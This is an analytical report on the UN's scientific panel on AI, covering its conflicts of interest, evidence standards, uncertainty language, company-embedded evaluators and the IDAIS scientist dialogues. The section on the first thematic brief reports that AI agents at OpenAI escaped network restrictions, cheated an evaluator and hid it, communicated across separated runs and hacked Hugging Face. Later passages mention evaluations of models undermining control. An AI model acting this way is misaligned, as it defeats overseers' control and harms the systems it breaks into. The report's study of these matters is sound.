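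Both governments had taken these positions before the report came out. China supported a UN institution that gives developing countries a voice, and the United States objected to the UN having any role. Neither position shows whether either government would accept a finding that was inconvenient for its own companies.

### Members who work for AI companies

Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. One is Joëlle Barral, a senior research director at Google DeepMind, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). People in such jobs know how companies build and test their systems, so a panel without them would have to rely more on outsiders' guesses.

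The preliminary report illustrates the difficulty. Its executive summary gives AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, as an example of AI's benefits to science. Most scientists would probably have picked the same example, but readers cannot find out whether an employee of the company proposed it, reviewed it or stayed out of the discussion.

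Members can also have a stake in particular ideas. At least seven of them wrote works listed in the report's bibliography. This is hard to avoid on a panel of leading researchers, and excluding their work would make the report worse. The usual precaution is to have someone else judge a member's work, but the Panel has published no rule requiring this.

### Donors and UN staff

In its resolution, the General Assembly gave the Panel no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources" and invited voluntary donations, which the UN must make public. The donors to the first report were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Spain had also co-led the negotiations over the resolution and hosted the Madrid meeting.

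Dependence on donations puts the co-chairs in an uncomfortable position, though there is no sign that any donor influenced the text. At a briefing in June, Bengio described the Panel as independent of every government and company, and also asked the governments in the room to keep paying for meetings like the one in Madrid.

The UN itself could also influence the panel. Its agencies compete for money and for responsibility over AI, as Oweke points out, so governments wanted UN staff to do only administrative work. They also did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which works on AI policy, to control the secretariat. The resolution therefore called for help from across the UN system. In practice, the office coordinates the secretariat, and Gill, who runs the office, also heads the secretariat.

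The preliminary report names 21 people in the secretariat. Eight staff from Gill's office handled coordination, fundraising and communications, and nine "rapporteurs" came from other parts of the UN, including UNESCO, the ITU and the human rights office. Three people from the UN University helped with editing and drafting. The report says that these three answered to the Panel on content, to protect its independence, but does not say the same of the rapporteurs.

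The Panel sometimes writes about the UN, which employs its secretariat. The Panel's report calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. Many governments share that opinion, and the members may have reached it on their own. But the platform would also benefit the UN, so a sceptical reader will want to know who first suggested it.

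### The critics' case

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism of these arrangements. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the Panel had asked the public to trust its independence without demonstrating it. The Panel had disclosed who its donors were, but not how much they gave, on what conditions, or how much was money and how much was help in kind. It had also published no declarations of its members' interests. The researchers stress that none of this is evidence of capture.

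Tucker and colleagues also argue that the report emphasizes advanced AI and catastrophic risk, covers the harms of existing systems in less depth, and so mirrors the research agendas of some prominent members. This criticism applies more to the publicity than to the report, which has whole sections on the economy, human rights and child safety. But they are right that the Panel did not explain how it ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether the emphasis came from the evidence or from the Panel's membership.

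These critics are friendly to the Panel, and Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed it. The article discloses this, and an editor's note adds that the website publishing the article has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Together they disclose more about the critique's possible conflicts of interest than the Panel's report does about any individual member's.

In September the criticism became more specific when Ahmed (2026) reported in the British outlet Byline Times that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it assesses. The article, headlined *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, appeared four days after the Panel's first thematic brief, on an incident at OpenAI.

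A tie to someone who funded a company is weaker than a job there, and the UN's acknowledgement does not show that money changed any finding. The episode was still avoidable, because members had to disclose their interests to the UN before their appointment. The UN could have published the important ones in February and explained how the Panel would handle them. Instead, the public heard about these ties from a journalist, which made it look as if the UN had hidden them.

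### The rules in force

Some protections are formal. Besides the resolution, the members are subject to the UN's regulations for experts on mission, under which each has promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source. The Panel alone decides what goes in its reports, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

Ressa described further safeguards to the Assembly in June, after the EU asked how the Panel managed conflicts of interest in practice. They include disclosures that members keep updating, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on who can enter meetings or see documents. These sound sensible, but outsiders cannot check from a verbal summary whether the Panel follows them.

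Britain had urged the members in February to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the result. In June it asked whether the methodology would be public, and the co-chairs did not answer that part of the question. When the preliminary report came out, several basic rules were still missing from the public record:

- what makes a conflict serious enough for a member to step aside
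- who decides this
- how much agreement a finding needs
- how the Panel chooses its topics and weighs evidence
- how outside experts will review drafts

A plenary of governments sets the rules at the IPCC and IPBES, but the UN Panel has to write its own because governments could not agree on them. Oweke sees this as a heavy burden for 40 people who meet mostly online and know little about UN procedure. It also allows the members to adopt strict rules without waiting for 193 governments to agree.

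### How other bodies handle conflicts of interest

Scientific committees have dealt with these problems for decades, especially in medicine, where a committee's advice can be worth billions to a drug company. Tucker and colleagues compare the disclosure rules of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the World Health Organization (WHO) and the IPCC. The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act, which advises the European Commission on general-purpose AI, is a fourth useful model.

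| Body | Who sees the declarations | What happens to experts with a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| EMA | The public, in a searchable database | Current employees of drug companies cannot join its scientific committees, and other interests can bar a member from particular decisions |
| WHO | WHO staff, who disclose relevant interests around meetings and reports | WHO can let them take part, exclude them from some of the work or exclude them altogether |
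| IPCC | A standing committee, in confidence | They must normally resolve the conflict or give up the role |
| EU AI Act panel | The public | Experts must be independent of AI providers, and the Commission's AI Office must manage other conflicts |
| UN Panel | The UN, under the resolution | No published rule when the preliminary report appeared |

WHO's secrecy during the 2009 swine flu pandemic damaged its reputation. It kept the names of its emergency committee's members confidential. The following year, the medical journal BMJ reported that experts who had worked on earlier WHO flu guidance had financial ties to companies that made flu drugs. An independent review later criticised WHO's handling of conflicts of interest but found no evidence of wrongdoing. By then, many people believed that drug companies had manufactured the alarm.

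The IPCC's approach protects privacy, which may help recruit experts. But it relies on outsiders trusting the committee that reads the forms, and a new body has had no time to earn that trust. The IPCC also distinguishes a conflict of interest from a strongly held opinion. An expert who is convinced that warming is dangerous but gains nothing personally from that conclusion has no conflict. The IPCC deals with strong opinions by putting people with different views on the same team.

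### Which rule would answer which complaint

The EU's rule would address the complaint about technology companies most completely, because it would exclude their employees. But the Panel would lose most of its inside knowledge, and the rule could even call Bengio's eligibility into question, because his non-profit, LawZero, is developing its own AI. A recusal rule like the EMA's would do less damage. If all four members from American technology companies withdrew from a passage about their employers, the other 36 members could still write it.

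Recusal works only if people can see it, so the Panel could publish each member's declaration of interests, as the EMA does, and list in every report which members stayed out of which sections. The declarations would also partly address Ukraine's concern. Rules designed for medicine focus on companies, but a UN form should also cover jobs at state banks, ministries and government laboratories. A member from an authoritarian country may still face pressure that a declaration would not reveal.

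To settle the complaint about donors, the UN would have to go beyond personal declarations and publish the size and conditions of each donation, along with any stake the donor has in an AI company. Tucker and colleagues also suggest a pooled fund, so that no government's money pays for a particular report. A pool would reduce a donor's influence over any one subject, though the Panel would still suffer if a large contributor left.

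The secretariat needs a different remedy. Tucker and colleagues propose a firewall between its staff and the scientific work. The simplest version would apply the three editors' rule to the rapporteurs as well, so that everyone who helps with the text answers to the Panel on content. Moving the secretariat out of Gill's office would be cleaner but would probably need money that the resolution did not provide.

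No conflict-of-interest rule would satisfy those who think the Panel gives catastrophic risk too much space, or those who, like India's delegate in June, want equal attention to benefits. Bengio's concern about catastrophe is an opinion, and by the IPCC's definition an opinion is not a conflict. The Panel could answer both criticisms by publishing its criteria for choosing topics and including members who disagree in each working group.

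Disagreement is harder to make public. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish summaries of its meetings and records of its deliberations. These would show how a finding changed, but they could expose a Chinese or Russian member who had contradicted an official position, or an employee who had criticised an employer. Members who expected to be identified would say less. The Panel could instead publish the competing views on a disputed finding, with the reasons for each and the number of members who held it, but not their names.

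## Gathering and weighing evidence on a fast-moving technology

Peer-reviewed journals are too slow to keep up with AI, so assessors also have to use less reliable sources and explain to governments how much to trust the findings.

### What assessors can use

Peer-reviewed papers have been through the strictest checks, because independent specialists have examined their methods. But even the big AI conferences, which are quicker than journals, take about four months to accept or reject a paper. The evidence on AI's effects also comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings, and economic studies favour large firms and formal jobs, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A labour ministry will not learn much from these studies if most of the country's workers are small farmers or street traders.

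Researchers can post preprints online much sooner than journals publish reviewed papers, but nobody has checked them. In 2020 a preprint from Egypt reported that ivermectin, a drug against parasites, greatly reduced deaths from Covid-19. Analysts who pooled the results of several trials included it, and their averages showed a large benefit. The website hosting the preprint withdrew it in July 2021, after critics found copied text and signs of faulty data. Without that trial, much of the apparent benefit disappeared.

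Developers' own test reports come from the people who know a model best, but those people also choose what to test and what to publish. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from August 2026, when Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public statement was not false, but most readers would have imagined a smaller number.

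A company's admission of failure is usually more believable than its announcement of success. But Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that AI companies can benefit from stories about startling machine behaviour because such stories make their models look powerful.

Outside evaluators have less reason to flatter a model, but they need the developer's permission to study it closely. METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models, was unusually open about this dependence in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. METR wrote that it depends on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage others from inviting investigators in. It acknowledged that this had affected some judgement calls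 in drafting and redaction, but stood by its conclusions.

Incident reports describe AI systems in real use, but nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both keep databases of AI incidents. A rise in the number of recorded incidents may reflect more incidents or just better reporting, and a country with a strict reporting law will look more dangerous than one without.

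How much weight a source deserves also depends on the claim. One well-documented incident is enough to prove that a model can deceive its testers. To find out how often models do this, assessors need many tests, planned in advance and run on several developers' models.

### Rules for sources without peer review

The Safety Report may cite work without peer review if it is of high quality. The interim edition listed some signs of quality: the source makes an original contribution, deals fairly with earlier research and objections, explains its methods and their limits, and has influenced other scientists. The first full edition also put an asterisk beside references published by AI companies and preprints on which at least half the authors worked for such companies.

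The asterisk is a useful warning that takes little effort to add. But the list leaves a lot to the writers' judgement, and the test of influence favours famous laboratories over careful newcomers.

The IPCC is stricter, partly because of a mistake in its 2007 report, which warned that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. The IPCC withdrew the claim in 2010. Its procedures now require authors to check the quality of any source from outside the journals and to make copies available to reviewers. They also rule out blogs and social media.

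A ban on citing blogs would severely weaken an AI assessment, because companies often disclose incidents in blog posts and METR publishes many of its findings on its own website. The requirement to keep copies of sources would be very useful for AI, since a company can rewrite a web page after an assessor has cited it.

### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

In its July 2026 report, the UN Panel cited a study finding that the length of "certain software tasks" AI systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months. Researchers measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it.

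The growth factor over any period is two raised to the power of the period divided by the doubling time. A doubling time of seven months gives 1.7 doublings a year, which multiplies the starting figure by about 3.3, while a doubling time of four months gives three doublings, which multiplies it by 8. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a person about half an hour. The table applies the two rates to that figure.

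| Age of the evidence | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 4 months | What half an hour becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 37 to 42 minutes |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times | 1.6 to 4 hours |
| 6 years | About 1,250 times | About 262,000 times | Four months to 63 years of full-time work |

An annual report is therefore badly out of date on this point by the time the next one appears, though a reader could still adjust for the trend. After six years, roughly the length of an IPCC cycle, the figure would be useless. The last row also shows how little a long extrapolation can predict, since it refers to tasks that would take a person 63 years, and nobody has a test with tasks that long.

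The rate of improvement may have changed. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR based the estimate on an index of many benchmarks, so it does not translate directly into a new doubling time for task length. When METR included other developers' models, the speed-up was 1.4 times.

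The calculation covers only software tasks, and a longer task is not necessarily harder. Copying out a long table takes hours but little skill. Length and difficulty are easily confused, as when the journalist Olivia Le Poidevin wrote in a wire story about the Panel's report that AI's "task complexity" was doubling. The calculation also leaves out safeguards and access, so an eightfold increase in task length does not mean eight times as much danger.

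A report's explanation of how developers train models may stay accurate for years, but its test scores can be obsolete within months. The Panel reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. Once nearly every leading model passes a test, assessors can no longer use it to tell which one is more capable.

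### Ways to publish faster

The Safety Report's team issued two Key Updates between its first and second full editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, in November, covered safeguards and how companies manage risk. Each covered only part of the field, so a reader couldn't tell whether the rest of the January 2025 report was still accurate. A short update also leaves less time for outside review than a full edition does.

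The UN Panel's thematic briefs are narrower still. The first came out as an "advance unedited version", which the Panel can correct later. This saves weeks of editing, but journalists and diplomats will mostly read the first version.

Medicine has a third method, the living review. Researchers decide in advance what question to ask, where to search and which studies to accept. They repeat the search, often every month, and revise their conclusion when new results justify it. The World Health Organization did this for Covid-19 drugs. In November 2020 it advised against giving remdesivir to hospital patients. In April 2022, after new trials, it suggested the drug for people with milder illness at high risk of hospitalization.

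Living reviews check each new study against the same rules, but nobody reassesses the document as a whole. Frequent updating also increases the chance that a random fluctuation will look like a discovery. Diplomats need a fixed text to cite, so every version needs a date and a permanent copy.

The method works best when many studies address the same question in similar ways, as drug trials do. Some AI questions nearly meet this condition, such as how much a model helps a beginner with a dangerous biology task. A panel could keep living tables of results on a few such questions and leave broader judgements to its annual report.

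### The first thematic brief

The UN Panel's first brief shows what experts can do in a few weeks. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI got past restrictions on their network access. They communicated across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

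METR's investigation, published on 26 August, covered events up to 13 July. The Panel published its brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. That was less than four weeks after METR's report and ten weeks after the last events the report covered.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* lists as its evidence the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. METR's investigation was valuable but limited. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They received more than a thousand full transcripts of the agents' work, too many to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

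OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and excluded the earlier incidents in training and the break-in to its own infrastructure. METR also did not check the technical report that OpenAI published the same day. The Panel therefore had to rely heavily on OpenAI's own account of those matters. OpenAI had hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but they were working for the company and so were not independent investigators.

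The Panel concluded that greater capability can help misaligned systems, whose goals conflict with what people intended, find loopholes and conceal what they do. It added that stopping this incident did not prove that people would keep control of more capable agents. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when one might happen. It made no recommendations but described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar dangers.

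In a press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used "loss of control" for any case where people cannot reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The Safety Report's narrower definition requires that there be no clear way to regain control. The summer's events are much closer to the Panel's definition. Bengio leads both groups, and a government comparing their reports could easily mistake the difference in definitions for a change in the evidence.

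The press release was also bolder than one would expect from a Panel that refused to predict. It said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a reprint of the UN's own news story, opened with that phrase. The incident is good evidence that one company's safeguards failed, but weaker evidence about safeguards in general, particularly as the Panel thought basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked.

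The most detailed criticism came two weeks later from Tucker and colleagues. They asked why the Panel had chosen this case and treated it as a new kind of risk from AI agents, when a company had failed to secure and supervise its own system. In their view, the Panel's wording moved the blame from OpenAI to the model. They wanted more attention to legal liability, which would give companies a reason to be careful whether or not anyone believed in catastrophic risk.

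They are right that the wording matters. The Panel explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for behaviour and did not imply a humanlike mind, but it also wrote that some agents "willingly" took risks for the group. A minister may fund research on training methods if the machine seems to have schemed, or write a liability law if the company seems to have been careless. But the two explanations are compatible, because OpenAI's security was poor and its agents also did things that their instructions did not call for. The Panel did discuss liability, and how hard it is to prove what caused a harm and what counts as reasonable care.

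### Telling readers how sure the experts are

The IPCC gives its authors two scales for expressing uncertainty. The first is confidence, which runs from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by asking how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how far it agrees (low, medium or high). The second is likelihood, which they use when they can estimate a probability:

| Term | Probability |
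|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Readers don't interpret these terms as the IPCC intends. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave sentences from IPCC reports to volunteers in 24 countries, in 17 languages, and asked what probabilities the sentences conveyed. The answers were too close to 50 percent, with people interpreting "very likely" as less probable than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" as more probable. The answers improved when the researchers printed the numbers beside the words in each sentence. An AI panel whose readers work in six official languages could easily print the numbers too.

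Neither AI assessment has relied on probabilities for its most disputed subject. The first full Safety Report said that opinion on loss of control varied "greatly", in a passage quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. Some experts considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. The UN Panel's September brief said that some experts found human extinction plausible while others thought it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate existed.

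This is honest, but it gives a government little to work with. Vague words also hide differences in how likely the scenarios are. In the second Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues called it "plausible" that AI progress by 2030 could slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Without further detail, a finance ministry can't tell which of the three to plan for.

Putting a percentage on the risk of extinction would be worse, because readers would mistake a guess for a measurement. The IPCC's confidence scale suits AI better, since it doesn't require a probability. Assessors could write that a finding rests on limited evidence with low agreement, and explain why. If they want numbers, they could report the full range of forecasts from named groups. The second Safety Report begins to do this by drawing on the Forecasting Research Institute.

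### Evidence that only companies can see

Much of the best evidence never appears in a journal or preprint. The UN Panel noted in July that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see the evidence and publish their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the six METR staff publish, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes,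 2026) reports that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI announced its own scheme a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The scheme covers METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. These organisations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | Access | The company's power over the findings |
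|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Three people for six days | Set the scope and could redact any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | The equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six people, with access like an employee's | Can require some redactions but cannot veto publication |
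| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six people for four months | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Six-week pilot | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

OpenAI's scheme drew criticism at once. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomed the choice of partners and pointed out that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily.

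Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot to find out whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. By 4 December it was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too far for Apollo to reach a definite answer, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If Apollo had not been free to disclose this, readers might have taken a report that found no problem as reassurance.

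METR says a thorough investigation of an incident would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). For the deepest investigations, METR would also want the company to retrain models without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

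### Whether an international panel could use it

Any panel can cite what these evaluators publish, as the UN Panel did in September, but its members cannot check a conclusion when the supporting evidence is redacted. If the UN Panel repeated METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, it would be relying on METR's judgement of evidence that Anthropic had mostly redacted.

Medicine regulators have a similar problem. The European Medicines Agency examines drug companies' confidential data and publishes its assessments with the commercial secrets removed. The agency can refuse to approve a drug if a company withholds a trial's results, but neither the UN Panel nor the Safety Report's team can compel a developer to disclose anything.

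Panel members could ask to see the redacted material under a confidentiality agreement. But the UN Panel includes two Chinese members and one Russian, and American companies would be very unlikely to show them how their most advanced models work. The US government might also forbid it. If only some members saw the material, the others would have to sign findings they couldn't check, and the Chinese government would have a good reason to reject the findings.

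A more practical option would be for the panel to set conditions for citing an evaluation. The evaluator would have to disclose who chose the scope, who paid, and whether redactions removed anything important to the conclusions. METR already does much of this. Its OpenAI report opens with a statement about the redactions, and in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an earlier Anthropic report, METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence. The panel could then lower its confidence in a finding when readers cannot see the evidence, and say so.

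Confidential access matters less for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Scientists in Beijing and Boston can run the same test on the same model and compare their results. A panel could ask laboratories in rival countries to do this, and use the results to judge how well evaluators' methods work before relying on them for closed models.

The new arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI could also skew a panel's evidence. Both companies are American, so a panel that relied on their evaluators would learn more about failures in American models than in Chinese ones. The Chinese government could cite the findings as proof that American companies were reckless, and the US government could complain that openness had made them look that way. Until developers in both countries accept similar scrutiny, assessors should state which companies outsiders have examined and avoid ranking countries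 by the number of problems found.

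## Running a confidential dialogue among scientists from rival states

A confidential dialogue is useful only if the organiser picks the right people and gives them reasons to talk openly. The usual model is the Pugwash Conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons through most of the Cold War.

### The Pugwash model

In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet and look for ways to reduce the nuclear danger. Two years later, 22 scientists met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, at a lodge owned by the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the meeting. Seven came from the United States, three from the Soviet Union and one from China. By late 2002 the Pugwash organization had held more than 275 meetings with a total attendance of over 10,000, according to *Scientific Culture and Its Role in International Negotiations*.

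Participants attend as private individuals and speak for no government or institution. Pugwash claims, in a description of itself reproduced in the same paper, that this allows a candour "seldom attained" in official negotiations. It adds that ideas reach governments quickly because many participants advise them or will later hold office. Jerome Wiesner, for example, attended the Moscow meeting in late 1960, weeks before becoming President Kennedy's science adviser.

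The Soviet scientists officially took part as private individuals, but the Soviet Academy of Sciences chose them, and senior Academy officials led the delegation. In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee argued that Moscow was using the conferences for propaganda.

### What Pugwash contributed to arms control

In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits Pugwash with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which has hosted and funded AI dialogues, and so has a stake in the comparison with Pugwash. In the 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued more carefully that contacts among scientists helped to change Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence.

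The clearest example concerns underground nuclear tests. The United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to check suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government thought they would be spies. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that would need no foreign staff. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered Kennedy three such stations along with two or three inspections a year.

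Within about three months, the private proposal appeared in a letter from Khrushchev, but the offer failed. Private conversations between American and Soviet representatives had led Khrushchev to believe that Washington would settle for a few inspections. Kennedy wanted eight to ten, and Khrushchev felt misled. An organiser can reduce the risk of such misunderstandings by having participants state in writing that an idea is their own and that no government has offered it.

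The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It left underground tests legal, so it needed no black boxes. A sceptic can therefore explain the treaty without crediting Pugwash. The Cuban missile crisis, public alarm about fallout and a common wish to slow the spread of the bomb gave both leaders reasons to sign, and they dropped the problem the scientists had tried to solve.

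The evidence that dialogue among scientists changed Soviet policy on missile defence is also mixed. American scientists spent much of the 1960s telling Soviet colleagues that defences would speed up the arms race, and the Soviet government later accepted limits on them in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But by then the United States had started building its own defences, which gave the Soviet government another reason to want a deal. The Pugwash conferences probably did more to teach each side's specialists the other's arguments than to cause any particular treaty.

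### Who runs IDAIS

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the closest equivalent for AI. Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit, runs the series. The forum began as a project of FAR.AI, an American AI safety organisation, and later became independent, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

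Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, recommended two grants to the Forum worth $1,167,513 in total. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists another $300,000 for IDAIS in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the IDAIS website. The rule is sensible, although Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

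### The five IDAIS meetings

The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. It produced a statement, released on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. Only four of the 19 signatories worked at Chinese institutions. CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the full text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The scientists warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. They asked governments to require registration of powerful models and independent audits of their developers. They also wanted red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, but did not define any.

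The next meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced a list. The Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, co-hosted it. Thirteen of the 24 signatories in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* were based in China, including the head of the developer Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Geoffrey Hinton also signed, perhaps remotely, since Concordia AI thinks he first visited China in 2025.

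According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its own power "unduly"
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines

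Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. A country would keep its access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met common standards.

The statement came out of technical and policy discussions on the first day. On the second day, the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

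The Venice meeting, held from 5 to 8 September 2024 and hosted by the Berggruen Institute, was supposed to work out how to enforce these lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). As in Beijing, the scientists turned their first day's discussions into a statement and then presented it to policymakers. About 30 people signed it, including Sam Bowman of Anthropic, a Singaporean official and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

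IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) made three proposals:

- Safety authorities in different countries would prepare for emergencies together, through incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires".
- Developers would have to present a convincing safety case before releasing any model above a set level of capability. Early-warning thresholds would show when a model was getting close to a red line.
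- Governments and philanthropists would pay for research on verification, so that states could check safety claims by developers and eventually by each other.

Two versions of this text are in circulation. The one Gardels printed has a funding target of a third of AI research and development, whereas the target in the other is only "a significant fraction". An organiser who wants governments to cite a statement should keep one dated official text.

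The group met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, in partnership with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The 32 signatories included two researchers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank linked to the Chinese government, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI. They discussed AI systems that deceive their makers. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that the group's earlier statements had treated such risks as mostly in the future, while the Shanghai statement said that some current systems already undermined their creators' efforts to control them. The statement called for safety assurance from developers, red lines with compliance that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design.

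The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Participants focused on cyberattacks and biological weapons. They predicted that people with very limited resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

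### How the requests changed

| Meeting | Red lines | Money for safety | International arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Wanted, but not defined | A third of developers' AI research spending, and a similar share from governments | A general coordination process |
| Beijing, 2024 | Five named | A third of AI research budgets | Institutions with enforcement powers, and market access tied to audits |
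| Venice, 2024 | Early-warning thresholds added | Global funds, with the share differing between versions | A body of national safety authorities, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Lines that outsiders can verify | Investment in safe-by-design research | A body to coordinate standards and verification |
| London, 2026 | Cyber capability thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release | Public investment, with no fixed share | Shared threat information, and coordinated screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

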